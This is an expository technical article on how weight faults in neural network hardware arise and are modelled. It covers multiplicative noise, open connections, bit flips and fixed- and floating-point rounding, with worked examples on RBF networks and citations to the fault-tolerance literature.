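# Open and multiplicative weight faults in neural networks: how they arise in hardware and training, and how they are modelled

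## Weights, faults and fault models

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines the signals of many simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each signal counts. Training chooses the weights, normally on a computer that stores them very precisely, but the hardware that later runs the network can be less precise. A chip may round each weight to a few binary digits, an analog memory cell may hold a value slightly off the intended one, and a connection may break, so that its weight has no effect. Researchers on fault tolerance study how much such damage worsens the network's performance and how to choose weights that withstand it. They mainly describe the damage as either multiplicative weight noise, which is a random error that scales with the size of the weight, or an open weight fault, which sets the weight to zero. Each description is a fault model,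 a mathematical rule for how a fault changes the weights and with what probability.

### Units, weights and training

The units of a neural network are arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each signal from the previous layer by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and usually applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, write the sums for a whole layer as $a^l = W^l a^{l-1} + b^l$, where $a^{l-1}$ is the vector of incoming signals, $W^l$ the matrix of weights and $b^l$ a vector of constants.

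Weights outnumber the other components of a neural network layer. Dzwonczyk (1991), in *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, counted $n^2$ weights, $n$ adders and $n$ threshold elements in a layer where $n$ units each take $n$ inputs. At $n = 100$, weights make up 98% of the components, which is a good practical reason to study weight faults first.

Much of the theory uses a small design, the radial basis function (RBF) network. It has one hidden layer between input and output, and its output is a plain weighted sum of what the hidden units put out. In the notation of Wang, Leung and colleagues (2018), in *l0-norm Based Algorithm for Training Fault Tolerant RBF Networks and Selecting Centers*,

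$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, a_j(x), \qquad a_j(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - c_j\rVert^2}{s}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of hidden units, $c_j$ is the centre of unit $j$, and $s$ sets the width. A unit puts out 1 when the input lies exactly on its centre and less and less as the input moves away. Once the designer has settled the centres and the width, only the weights remain to train, and the output is linear in them: double $w_j$ and the contribution of unit $j$ doubles. An error in a weight therefore passes straight to the output with no nonlinear function in the way, and averages over random faults come out as exact formulas. Deep networks stack many nonlinear layers, so a formula for the RBF case is only a guide to what happens there.

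Training needs examples, $N$ inputs $x_i$ with their target outputs $y_i$, and a measure of failure. The usual measure here is the mean squared error,

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Gradient descent starts from some set of weights and repeatedly moves each one a small step down the slope of $E$, $w_j \leftarrow w_j - \mu\,\partial E/\partial w_j$, where $\mu$ is the step size. For the RBF network, the slope with respect to $w_j$ is $-\frac{2}{N}\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))\,a_j(x_i)$, so a weight grows if the output is too low on the inputs where its unit is active, and shrinks if the output is too high there.

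Suppose the target output is 1 and every hidden unit outputs 1. One network reaches the target with a single unit of weight 1, and another with ten identical units of weight 0.1 each. Both have zero training error, as does any network of ten such units whose weights add up to 1. Where gradient descent stops depends on the starting weights. If all ten start at 0, their gradients stay equal and the weights rise together to 0.1. If one starts at 1 and the other nine at 0, the gradient is already zero and the weights don't change. Training error gives no reason to prefer one of these solutions over another, as long as the weights keep their trained values.

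### The ideal network and the implemented network

The weights a chip runs with may differ from the weights that training produced. Sum (2007), in *Towards an objective function based framework for fault tolerant learning*, distinguishes the unknown system that produced the data, the ideal network that training finds, and the implemented network that ends up in hardware. Conventional learning theory treats the ideal and implemented networks as the same, but Sum lets them differ and treats the implemented weights as random. If training produced the weights $w$, the chip runs with weights $\tilde w$ with probability $P(\tilde w \mid w)$. This conditional probability is the fault model. Because it depends on $w$, a designer has some control over the distribution of damage through the choice of $w$.

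The quantity to minimise is then the error of the implemented network, averaged over everything the fault model allows:

$$L(w) = \int E(\tilde w)\, P(\tilde w \mid w)\, d\tilde w$$

with a sum in place of the integral when only finitely many fault patterns exist. The weights with the lowest $L$ need not be the weights with the lowest $E$. Sum's illustration is a network that its designer has pruned, removing every redundant unit in the hope of better results on new data. Each remaining unit now matters, and if one dies on the chip the performance drops sharply.

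In one of Sum's fault models, with probability $1-q$ no unit fails, and with probability $q$ exactly one of the $M$ hidden units fails, each being equally likely. When a unit fails, the single-unit network outputs 0 instead of 1, a squared error of 1, so $L = q$. The ten-unit network outputs 0.9, a squared error of 0.01, so $L = 0.01q$, a hundredth of the single-unit network's $L$, although the two networks have the same error without faults.

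Part of that hundredfold advantage comes from the fault model, which gives both networks the same chance of a failure even though the larger one has ten parts that can fail. If the larger network's failure probability is $10q$ instead, the advantage shrinks to tenfold.

The quantity being averaged also matters. For an ideal network, maximising the probability of the data and maximising its logarithm lead to the same weights. Sum points out that the two can lead to different weights when averaged over faults, since the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Duddu and colleagues use a definition without an average, in which a network is $\epsilon$-fault tolerant if its faulty output stays within $\epsilon$ of its intact output. With one dead unit, the ten-unit network meets this definition for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the single-unit network only for $\epsilon = 1$.

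*Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) uses "fault tolerance" only for proper operation despite a failure, and "graceful degradation" for a slow loss of accuracy as damage mounts. It also distinguishes operational fault tolerance, where the network is trained in a fault-free environment and damaged afterwards, from learning fault tolerance, where faults are present during training. Sum's framework, described above, falls under operational fault tolerance.

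### What a fault model has to specify

Digital hardware engineers often distinguish a fault's physical cause from its numerical effect. The review *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023) calls the cause the fault model and the effect the error model, and notes that the two tend to merge in application-level work, which considers no particular hardware. $P(\tilde w \mid w)$ combines the two in this way. To specify it, a researcher has to decide which weights a fault can affect, how much it changes them, whether they fail independently, and how long the damage lasts.

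Damage can affect every weight or only a few. In *RACE-AIMC*, Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026) simulate analog chips in which writing and reading add some error to every memory cell, while only 0.02% to 0.5% of cells are stuck at a wrong value.

Dzwonczyk considered two extremes of fault size, weights that drop to zero and weights that jump to the limit of their range, and argued that these give a cautious estimate because a small disturbance is unlikely to cause a failure where an extreme one would not. But the same design change can make a network more tolerant of one extreme and less tolerant of the other. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989) damaged the weights of a trained CMAC, an early design in which nearby inputs share some of their weights. More generalisation, which in a CMAC means more sharing, made the network less sensitive to lost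 weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum. Testing only for lost weights would therefore have misled a designer about the effect of saturated ones.

Assuming that faults are independent simplifies the mathematics more than any other assumption. Wang and colleagues let each weight have its own relative error and its own chance of an open connection, independent of the other weights. Faults in real hardware are not always independent. Duddu and colleagues describe accelerators in which one arithmetic unit, with its attached memory, serves many network units across several layers, so a single defect zeroes many values together. If all ten weights of 0.1 pass through the same defective memory, the ten-unit network loses its whole output, just as the single-unit network does. Kulakov and colleagues warn that even the effects of independent failures do not simply add up. In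 the ten-unit network, two dead units reduce the output to 0.8 and give a squared error of 0.04, four times the squared error from one dead unit.

Faults can be permanent, intermittent or momentary. A cell stuck at one value is a permanent fault, while electrical noise in reading a cell differs at every reading. Intermittent faults disappear and return at irregular intervals. Dzwonczyk analyses the network with its fault held fixed, and treats a fault that changes over time as a series of fixed faults. This is adequate for finding the error at any given moment, but it doesn't show what errors a chip's user will see over a year.

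### Many chips, or many uses of one chip

Suppose the connection in the single-unit network is open with probability 0.1. If breaks are permanent, a factory that makes 1,000 chips gets about 900 that work perfectly and about 100 that always output 0. If the break is redrawn at each use, every chip fails on about one use in ten. The average error $L$ is 0.1 in both cases.

The two situations are very different for a chip's owner. If the faults are momentary, the owner can repeat the calculation and take the majority answer, but repetition doesn't help with a dead chip. The factory can find the 100 dead chips by testing and throw them away, but testing cannot sort chips that all fail equally often. When faults occur independently at each use, the long-run error of every chip is close to $L(w)$. Permanent faults leave each chip with the error $E(\tilde w)$ of its own $\tilde w$, and only the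 average over many chips is close to $L(w)$.

Measurements on real silicon show both permanent and run-to-run errors, with the permanent part larger. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a small image classifier that computes with capacitors, and ran 4,078 test images ten times through each of five chips. Accuracy varied between runs on the same chip with a standard deviation below 0.14%, while the shortfall against the software version ranged from 0.84% to 2.18% across chips. Five chips is a small sample, and the designers had predicted a 0.39% shortfall from the circuit layout, so that part is an offset common to all the chips and not a random fault. Still, a simulation that drew new errors for every image would misrepresent these chips.

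Yousuf and Lueker-Boden make the same point about their simulator, which lets each simulated chip keep its own error pattern between uses because real chips do. A persistent error can also be measured and subtracted, unlike one that changes with every use. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden run 3,000 inputs through a chip, compare its output scores with those of the exact digital network, and subtract the average difference from then on.

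An average over chips can also hide the bad ones. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a search for the most harmful combination of weight errors when each error is kept within a small bound. The worst combinations pushed the error rate close to 100% on representative networks. Random simulation did not come close to finding them, even after 100,000 runs, when the average looked settled. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations may be extremely rare in production. For practical use they prefer a percentile, such as the accuracy that only the worst 1% of chips fall below. That figure is probably more useful than $L$ to a factory that sells chips one at a time, though $L$ is far easier to calculate and most of the theory relies on it.

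### Origins of the field

These questions became practical with the first neural chips. In 1989 Intel announced the 80170 ETANN, an analog chip with 64 neurons and 10,240 synapses (weights in hardware), according to the Computer History Museum. A later Intel chip, the Ni1000, was all digital and had 1,024 neurons, as Tech Monitor reported. Many people expected neural networks to survive damage because they spread information over so many weights, but Dzwonczyk complained in 1991 that nobody had quantified this tolerance. Murray and Edwards added analog noise to the weights during training (*Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*). Segee (1992) trained with random intermittent faults and obtained an RBF-type network that could lose any single weight without performing worse (*Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance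 of artificial neural networks*). Many of the methods from those years were rules of thumb, and Sum's 2007 framework was an attempt to find out what, if anything, they minimised. Chi-Sing Leung and John Sum then worked through one fault model after another for RBF networks. *RBF Networks Under the Concurrent Fault Situation* (Leung and Sum, 2012) treats multiplicative noise and open faults together, and *A Regularizer Approach for RBF Networks Under the Concurrent Weight Failure Situation* (Leung, Wan and Feng) derives a training objective for the combination. The literature on hardware faults in deep learning has since grown much larger, and *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* draws on 220 articles published since January 2019. That review leaves out faults that affect only stored weights, because error-correcting codes typically protect the memories that hold them.

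## Multiplicative weight noise: what the model says

Multiplicative weight noise gives every weight a random relative error, so that a trained weight $w$ becomes

$$\tilde w = (1+b)\,w$$

where $b$ is a random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A $b$ of 0.1 makes the weight 10% too large, and a $b$ of −0.1 makes it 10% too small. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the independent relative errors all come from one distribution, so their typical size can't depend on the weight.

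The mean of $\tilde w$ is $w$, so the noise doesn't bias weights up or down. The error is $bw$, with standard deviation $\sigma|w|$, so it grows in proportion to the weight, and a weight of zero stays at zero. A weight changes sign only if $b$ falls below −1, which makes the error larger than the weight.

Sum illustrates the model with two weights, 0.1 and 1, and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. The standard deviation of $b$ is then 0.1, so the errors in the two weights have standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1. If $b$ is Gaussian, the smaller weight falls between 0.08 and 0.12 about 95% of the time, and the larger one between 0.8 and 1.2. A weight changes sign only if $b$ is more than ten standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of less than $10^{-23}$.

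Suppose these are the output weights of an RBF network and both hidden units output 1. The network's output is 1.1 without noise, and the noise gives it a variance of $0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101$, 99% of which comes from the larger weight.

### Additive noise and the effect of scaling

Additive weight noise follows the rule $\tilde w = w + e$, where the variance of $e$, $\tau^2$, does not depend on $w$. In the two-weight example, additive noise causes the same output variance as multiplicative noise when $\tau^2$ is 0.00505, a standard deviation of 0.071 for both weights. That is a 7% error for the weight of 1, slightly less than before, and a 71% error for the weight of 0.1. If the noise is Gaussian, the smaller weight has an 8% chance of changing sign. Additive noise also disturbs weights of zero.

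A design that suits one kind of noise can be bad for the other. If every unit puts out 1, multiplicative noise gives an output variance of $\sigma^2$ for the single unit of weight 1 and $10 \times 0.01\,\sigma^2 = 0.1\,\sigma^2$ for the ten identical units of weight 0.1. Additive noise gives $\tau^2$ and $10\,\tau^2$. Spreading the output over ten small weights therefore cuts the variance tenfold under multiplicative noise but raises it tenfold under additive noise. The reduction disappears if all ten weights share the same $b$.

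The two kinds of noise also respond differently if a designer multiplies all weights by a constant $c$ before storing them and divides by $c$ after reading them. With additive noise, the recovered weight is

$$\frac{cw + e}{c} = w + \frac{e}{c}$$

and the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared weight over the noise variance, rises from $w^2/\tau^2$ to $c^2w^2/\tau^2$. With multiplicative noise the constant cancels, $(1+b)cw/c = (1+b)w$, and the ratio is $1/\sigma^2$ for every $c$.

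Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, used this trick against bit flips, in which a stored 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. They tested ResNet50, an image classifier, with its weights in an 8-bit fixed-point format and each bit flipping with probability $10^{-4}$. Accuracy was 14.38% when they scaled the largest weight in each layer to 1.0, and 68.80% when they scaled it to 1.97, just inside the limit of the format. The undamaged network scored 72.26%. In fixed point, flipping a given bit changes the stored number by the same amount whatever the weight, so it makes sense that the errors respond to scaling as additive noise does. The method is limited by the range of the format, and accuracy on the smaller ResNet18 dropped sharply once the scaled weights overflowed.

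### Early analyses of sensitivity

The variance calculations above rely on an output that is linear in the weights. Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, studied a much less linear case, layers of threshold units that output +1 if their weighted sum is positive and −1 otherwise. They approximated the probability of a wrong output as a function of the percentage change in the weights. This probability rises with the percentage change and with the number of layers, but it hardly depends on the number of units per layer or of weights per unit, as long as both are around 100 or more.

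Dzwonczyk, who built on Stevenson's work, treats the weights of one unit geometrically, as a vector with one component per input. The unit outputs +1 for inputs on the vector's side of the hyperplane that passes through the origin perpendicular to it. A weight fault rotates the vector and tilts the hyperplane, so the unit misclassifies only the inputs that lie between the old and new hyperplanes. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the misclassified fraction is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the original and faulty vectors.

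Multiplicative noise adds an error vector to the arrow. With many weights of similar size, this vector is about $\sigma$ times as long as the arrow and nearly perpendicular to it. So $\tan\theta \approx \sigma$, and the probability of a wrong output is

$$P \approx \frac{\arctan \sigma}{\pi}$$

or 3.2% for $\sigma = 0.1$. The number of weights has dropped out, in line with what Stevenson and colleagues found.

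Units in the second layer also have noisy weights, and some of their inputs have the wrong sign. Dzwonczyk treats a wrong input as a correct input with the sign of its weight reversed, since the product is the same. If 3.2% of the inputs are wrong, independently of each other, the same geometry gives an error rate of about 12% in the second layer and 23% in the third. These figures are for random weights and inputs, and a trained network may do better or worse.

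Choi and Choi (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer perceptron with differentiable activation functions*, treated networks of smooth units, where calculus applies. A small weight error changes the output $y$ by roughly the error times the slope $\partial y/\partial w_i$, so to first order the output variance is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \tau^2 \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

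for multiplicative and additive noise respectively. Choi and Choi derived sensitivity formulas for both kinds, first for one specific input and then for inputs in general. Many sets of weights can realise nearly the same function, and they wanted a way to pick a set that tolerates errors. Their formulas agreed well with simulations for small weight errors. With large errors the slope at the original weights is no longer a good guide.

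Piché (1992), in *Robustness of feedforward neural networks*, also considered random weights and inputs, and found that the error at each layer's output is larger than the error at its input. He concluded that such networks are not inherently robust, contrary to what many people expected at the time. In *The selection of weight accuracies for Madalines* (1995), he turned the analysis into a method for choosing the accuracy of a network's weights. Networks of threshold units need more accurate weights than networks of smooth, S-shaped units to achieve the same variance of the output error.

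The angle formula may explain this. A threshold unit that flips from +1 to −1 makes a squared error of 4, so its mean squared error is about $4\sigma/\pi$, or 0.13 at $\sigma = 0.1$. For a linear unit with the same average output power, the error is $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. Halving $\sigma$ divides the linear unit's error by four but the threshold unit's only by two, so a threshold network needs much more accurate weights to reach a low error.

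A later paper, *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Perceptron*, argues that Piché's model does not match real networks closely and restricts the size of the errors too severely. His formulas are therefore safer as a guide to the effects of depth and unit type than as a prediction for a particular trained network.

### The distribution of the relative error

The mean and variance of $b$ do not determine its distribution. Wang and colleagues do not specify the distribution's shape. Sum assumes a Gaussian, after simulating rounding errors. A bounded distribution suits hardware whose makers guarantee a maximum error. The simplest is the uniform distribution between $-\sqrt3\,\sigma$ and $\sqrt3\,\sigma$. A lognormal distribution suits errors that build up as a product of many small factors. It sets $1+b = e^z$ with $z$ Gaussian, so $1+b$ is always positive. For $b$ to average zero, $z$ needs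 a mean of $-\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma^2)$. If $z$ had mean zero, the noise would increase the weights' magnitudes on average.

At $\sigma = 0.1$ a designer would rarely notice the difference between these distributions. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the tails are clearly different:

| Distribution of $b$ ($\sigma = 0.5$) | Chance that the weight changes sign | Chance that the weight exceeds 2.5 times its intended value |
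|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0 | 1.5% |

Even then, the shape of the distribution makes no difference to the mean squared error of a network that is linear in its weights. Squaring the output error leaves terms in $b$ and in products of two $b$'s, and if the $b$'s are independent, the averages of these terms depend only on the mean and variance. In a unit with many weights of similar size, the sum of the errors is also close to Gaussian, whatever the shape of each one. The shape starts to matter if a few large weights produce most of the output, since the other errors then can't average out a single extreme $b$. It also matters to a factory that cares about its worst 1% of chips, and for one of Sum's training objectives, the logarithm of the probability of the data under noise, because his closed formula for it relies on a Gaussian $b$.

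### Flipped bits

Radiation, heat or a supply voltage set too low can flip bits in memory. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and its value is

$$w = \pm\, m \times 2^{E-127}$$

where the mantissa bits set $m$, between 1 and 2, and the exponent bits spell out the whole number $E$. Flipping exponent bit $j$, counted from 0, changes $E$ by $2^j$. This multiplies the weight by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Flipping the sign bit gives $b = -2$. For a stored weight of 0.1, single flips have these effects:

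| Flipped bit | New weight | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top mantissa bit | 0.069 | −0.31 |
| Lowest exponent bit ($j=0$) | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Exponent bit $j=2$ | 1.6 | 15 |
| Top exponent bit ($j=7$) | $3.4 \times 10^{37}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Sign bit | −0.1 | −2 |

Every row fits the form $\tilde w = (1+b)w$, but the small-noise model is still a poor description. Suppose each sign bit flips with probability $p$. Then $b$ has mean $-2p$ and variance $4p(1-p)$. At $p = 10^{-5}$, ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.6% has the same variance. Ordinary noise of that size changes every weight slightly, whereas sign flips reverse about one weight in 100,000 and leave the rest unchanged. A first-order formula based on slopes therefore fails for the reversed weights. Dzwonczyk thought a reversed weight physically unlikely and used it only to pass errors between layers, but in digital memory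 a single bit flip can reverse a weight.

The mean and variance are not useful for describing exponent-bit flips. If the top exponent bit flips with probability $10^{-5}$, the average value of a weight of 0.1 is about $3.4 \times 10^{32}$, even though almost every copy of the weight is still exactly 0.1 and none is near the average. Including such flips in $\sigma^2$ would be meaningless, so they need a separate fault model with an explicit flip probability.

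The factor also depends on the weight. Flipping exponent bit 2 multiplies 0.1 by 16 but divides 1.0 by 16, because that bit is 0 in 0.1 and 1 in 1.0. Flipping the top exponent bit of a stored zero turns it into 2, whereas multiplying zero by any $b$ leaves it at zero. Exponent flips therefore break the assumption that $b$ has the same distribution for every weight.

This dependence probably explains why scaling helps floating-point weights too. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assumed that the top exponent bit never flips, and got the best results by scaling the weights to just under 2. A floating-point number is below 2 whenever its top exponent bit is 0, so the stored weight stays below 2 however many other bits flip. After division by $c$, the damaged weight is below $2/c$, so the largest possible error shrinks as $c$ grows, as it would with additive noise. With 32-bit weights and a flip rate of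 $10^{-3}$, ResNet50 reached 4.83% accuracy when the largest weight in each layer was 1.0 and 53.78% when it was 1.9999. Once a stored weight reaches 2, a single flip in one of several other exponent bits can raise it above 131,000.

In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) avoid the small-error assumption. They calculate the expected squared error for independent bit flips in several number formats, then compare the formats in simulation. Their basic test network has one hidden layer of 256 units, and they average about 100 random trials at each flip rate. Across image, speech and anomaly-detection tasks, networks with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights fell to chance accuracy at a flip rate of about $10^{-5}$. For 784-pixel images in ten classes, the basic network has about 203,000 weights, so at that rate the top exponent bit flips in two weights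 on average. Networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 remained usable up to about $10^{-3}$. Every flip in those networks changes a weight's sign, which suggests that flips in the exponent bits, not the sign bit, ruin the floating-point networks.

Integer weights rank between the two. A bit flip in an integer weight is additive, and for a $B$-bit integer the error variance is $p(1-p)(4^B-1)/3$ whatever the weight's value. In practice, the weights of a layer usually share a scale factor and an offset, and a flip in the scale factor multiplies every weight in the layer by about the same amount. This multiplicative noise isn't independent across weights, so spreading the output over many weights doesn't protect against it. Such flips are rare, however. In a layer of 10,000 eight-bit weights, a 32-bit scale factor and an eight-bit offset together make up only 0.05% of the bits.

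Floating point ranks last here largely because of one bit in each weight, the top exponent bit. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh protected that bit, and their floating-point networks were more robust than their 8-bit fixed-point ones. The fixed-point networks failed so often at a flip rate of $10^{-3}$ that they were tested at $10^{-4}$ instead.

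## Number rounding as a source of weight noise

Digital hardware stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so it can represent only finitely many values. Rounding to one of these values slightly changes nearly every trained weight. How closely these rounding errors follow the multiplicative model depends on how the number format spaces its values.

### Fixed point and floating point

A fixed-point format keeps the binary point in the same place in every number. Sum uses an eight-bit example with one bit for the sign, two for the whole part and five for the fraction. The number 3.125 is 11.00100 in binary, or 2 + 1 + 1/8, so the format stores it exactly. Neighbouring values are a step of $\Delta = 1/32$ apart, and both 3.124 and 3.126 become 3.125. Rounding to the nearest value gives

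$$\tilde w = w + e, \qquad |e| \le \Delta/2$$

for every weight within the range. If the weights spread over many steps, $e$ is about equally likely to lie anywhere between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, and its variance is $\Delta^2/12$. Fixed-point rounding is therefore a kind of additive noise, with errors of the same typical size in a weight of 3 and a weight of 0.1. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) models it in this way, with one constant bound on every rounding error as long as no number overflows the range.

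In the floating-point form $\pm m \times 2^e$, with $m$ between 1 and 2, the exponent moves the binary point. With $t$ stored mantissa bits, also called fraction bits, the possible values of $m$ are $2^{-t}$ apart, so rounding changes $m$ by at most $2^{-(t+1)}$. Since $m$ is at least 1, the relative error is no larger than that:

$$\mathrm{fl}(w) = w(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u = 2^{-(t+1)}$$

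Here $\mathrm{fl}(w)$ is the stored value and $u$ is the unit roundoff. The factor $2^e$ cancels, so the bound is the same for large and small weights. Rounding error therefore has the form of multiplicative weight noise, with $\delta$ in place of $b$ and a fixed limit on the size of $\delta$. For 32-bit numbers, $u$ is $2^{-24}$, or about six parts in 100 million.

The difference is easier to see with eight bits. The industry standard *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023) includes the E4M3 format, which has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. The table compares E4M3 with Sum's fixed-point format.

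| Weight | Fixed point | Relative error | E4M3 | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | −100% | 0.00195 | +95% |
| 0.01 | 0 | −100% | 0.00977 | −2.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.09375 | −6.3% | 0.1016 | +1.6% |
| 1.1 | 1.09375 | −0.6% | 1.125 | +2.3% |
| 3.3 | 3.3125 | +0.4% | 3.25 | −1.5% |

The floating-point error stays around 2% from 0.01 to 3.3, while the fixed-point error shrinks from 100% to 0.4%. At 0.001, both errors are large. E4M3's exponent range ends at 1/64, and below that its values, called subnormal numbers, are evenly spaced 1/512 apart. Magnitudes below 1/1024 round to zero. Close to zero, a floating-point format is therefore a fixed-point format with a small step, and the bound $|\delta| \le u$ no longer holds.

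### Sum's eight-bit experiment

Sum used a fixed-point format to justify the multiplicative model. He drew 10,000 numbers uniformly between −4 and 4, rounded them to the eight-bit format above and plotted the relative errors. Their variance was 0.0054, and from the histogram he concluded that $b$ could be treated as Gaussian with mean zero. The choice of a fixed-point format is odd, because the multiplicative model assumes errors that grow with the weight, and fixed-point errors don't.

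The variance can be worked out by hand. A number smaller than 1/64 rounds to zero, so $b = -1$ and $b^2 = 1$. The probability of drawing such a number is 1/256, which adds $1/256 = 0.0039$ to the average of $b^2$. For the numbers that round to $\pm k/32$, let $x = 32|w|$ be the size of the number measured in steps. They add

$$\frac{1}{128}\int_{k-1/2}^{k+1/2}\left(\frac{k}{x}-1\right)^2 dx$$

The result is 0.0011 for $k=1$ and 0.0004 for all larger $k$ together.

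| Size of the number | Share of the numbers | Contribution to the variance | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/64 (rounds to 0) | 0.4% | 0.0039 | 72% |
| 1/64 to 3/64 (rounds to 1/32) | 0.8% | 0.0011 | 20% |
| Above 3/64 | 98.8% | 0.0004 | 8% |

The total is 0.0054, the same as Sum's figure. (The mean of $b$ is −0.0027, so its square is negligible.) So about 72% of the variance comes from about 39 of the 10,000 numbers, which rounding has in effect disconnected, as an open weight fault would. Sum's histogram runs only from −0.1 to 0.1, so it doesn't show their errors of 100%.

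A Gaussian with this variance describes the other 99.6% poorly. Its standard deviation is 7.3%, so it puts 17% of the errors beyond ±10%, when the true share is 2%. It also gives a median error size of 5%, when the true median is 0.4%.

The mismatch is much worse for the squared error in the weights, which is the error that affects an RBF network's output. Under the multiplicative model, the mean squared weight error is $\sigma^2$ times the mean squared weight, which for Sum's numbers is $0.0054 \times 16/3 = 0.029$. The real value is $\Delta^2/12 = 0.00008$, about 350 times smaller. A weight that rounds to zero loses all of its value, but its magnitude was at most 1/64. Training a network to withstand $\sigma^2 = 0.0054$ would therefore prepare it for far more damage than this rounding does. A $\sigma$ of only 0.4% matches the real squared error.

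The effect of rounding also depends on how the weights are distributed. Sum's numbers were uniform, but Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, note that the weights of trained layers often end up close to a Gaussian with mean zero. They use a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$ for a layer with $n$ units. With $n = 500$ the standard deviation is 0.045, and Sum's format would round 27% of the weights to zero. Multiplying the weights by a constant before storage, as Fuengfusin and Tamukoh did against bit flips, prevents most of these weights from rounding to zero. If the largest weight is 4.5 standard deviations from zero and is scaled to 4, only about 1.4% of the weights round to zero.

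### Rounding during the computation

Storage is only the first place where rounding happens. Every multiplication and addition also produces a number that the hardware has to round. The standard model of floating-point arithmetic gives each operation its own small relative error:

$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u$$

where $\circ$ stands for any of the basic operations. A unit with two inputs needs two products and one sum, so the hardware gets

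$$\bigl(w_1x_1(1+\delta_1) + w_2x_2(1+\delta_2)\bigr)(1+\delta_3) = w_1(1+\delta_1)(1+\delta_3)\,x_1 + w_2(1+\delta_2)(1+\delta_3)\,x_2$$

The right-hand side is an exact calculation with slightly different weights. Rounding during the computation therefore has the same effect as relative errors in the weights, even if the stored weights are error-free. Numerical analysts call the smallest relative change that accounts for a computed result its backward error.

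Beuzeville and colleagues extended this argument to whole networks. In a unit with $n$ inputs, each weight collects at most $n$ factors of the form $1+\delta$. Their product is $1+\theta$, with

$$|\theta| \le \gamma_n = \frac{nu}{1-nu}$$

provided that $nu$ is below 1. For 500 inputs and 32-bit arithmetic, $\gamma_n$ is 0.003%.

The nonlinear function that each unit applies to its sum, known as the activation function, needs separate treatment. Suppose the hardware computes $\varphi(z)$ with a relative error of at most $\ell u$, where $\ell$ depends on the function and the software. To express this as an error in the weights, Beuzeville and colleagues divide it by the condition number

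$$\kappa(z) = \left|\frac{z\,\varphi'(z)}{\varphi(z)}\right|$$

which is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. Their Theorem 2 puts the pieces together. For a network of $p$ layers with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_p$, the computed output $\hat y$ satisfies

$$\hat y = \varphi_p\bigl((W_p+\Delta W_p)\,\varphi_{p-1}(\cdots\varphi_1((W_1+\Delta W_1)x)\cdots)\bigr), \qquad |\Delta W_i| \le \gamma_{\,n_{i-1}+\ell_i/\kappa_i}\,|W_i|$$

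where the inequality holds for every single weight and $n_{i-1}$ is the number of inputs to layer $i$. To first order, the relative error in a weight is at most $(n+\ell/\kappa)u$. It grows in proportion to the number of inputs, with an extra term for the activation function.

That extra term can be larger than $n$. For the S-shaped function tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues found $\ell = 2$ on their system. At $z = 1$, the condition number is 0.55 and the activation function adds only 3.6 to $n$. At $z = 5$, where tanh has almost levelled off at 1, the condition number is 0.0009 and the function adds about 2,200. In a layer with 500 inputs, that is over four times what the sum contributes.

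The output of such a unit is still within $2u$ of the correct value for its input. The equivalent weight error is large because the output hardly responds to the weights there, so it takes a big change in the weights to produce even a tiny change in the output. Beuzeville and colleagues nevertheless recommend higher precision for activation functions in these flat regions, since low precision could quickly push all the outputs to 1 or −1.

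The bound of $nu$ assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If each error instead has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, many of them cancel. The bound on $|\theta|$ is then about $\lambda\sqrt n\,u$, and it holds with a probability of at least $1-2e^{-\lambda^2/2}$ for a chosen $\lambda$. Covering every weight in a network at once takes a fairly large $\lambda$. A 99% guarantee for all of the roughly 897,000 weights in one of the paper's networks needs $\lambda \approx 6.2$. For 500 inputs, the bound then falls from $500u$ to about $138u$. If the weights are also independent with mean zero, the contribution of the sum drops to a constant times $u$, whatever the number of inputs. Beuzeville and colleagues estimate this constant at around 2.5.

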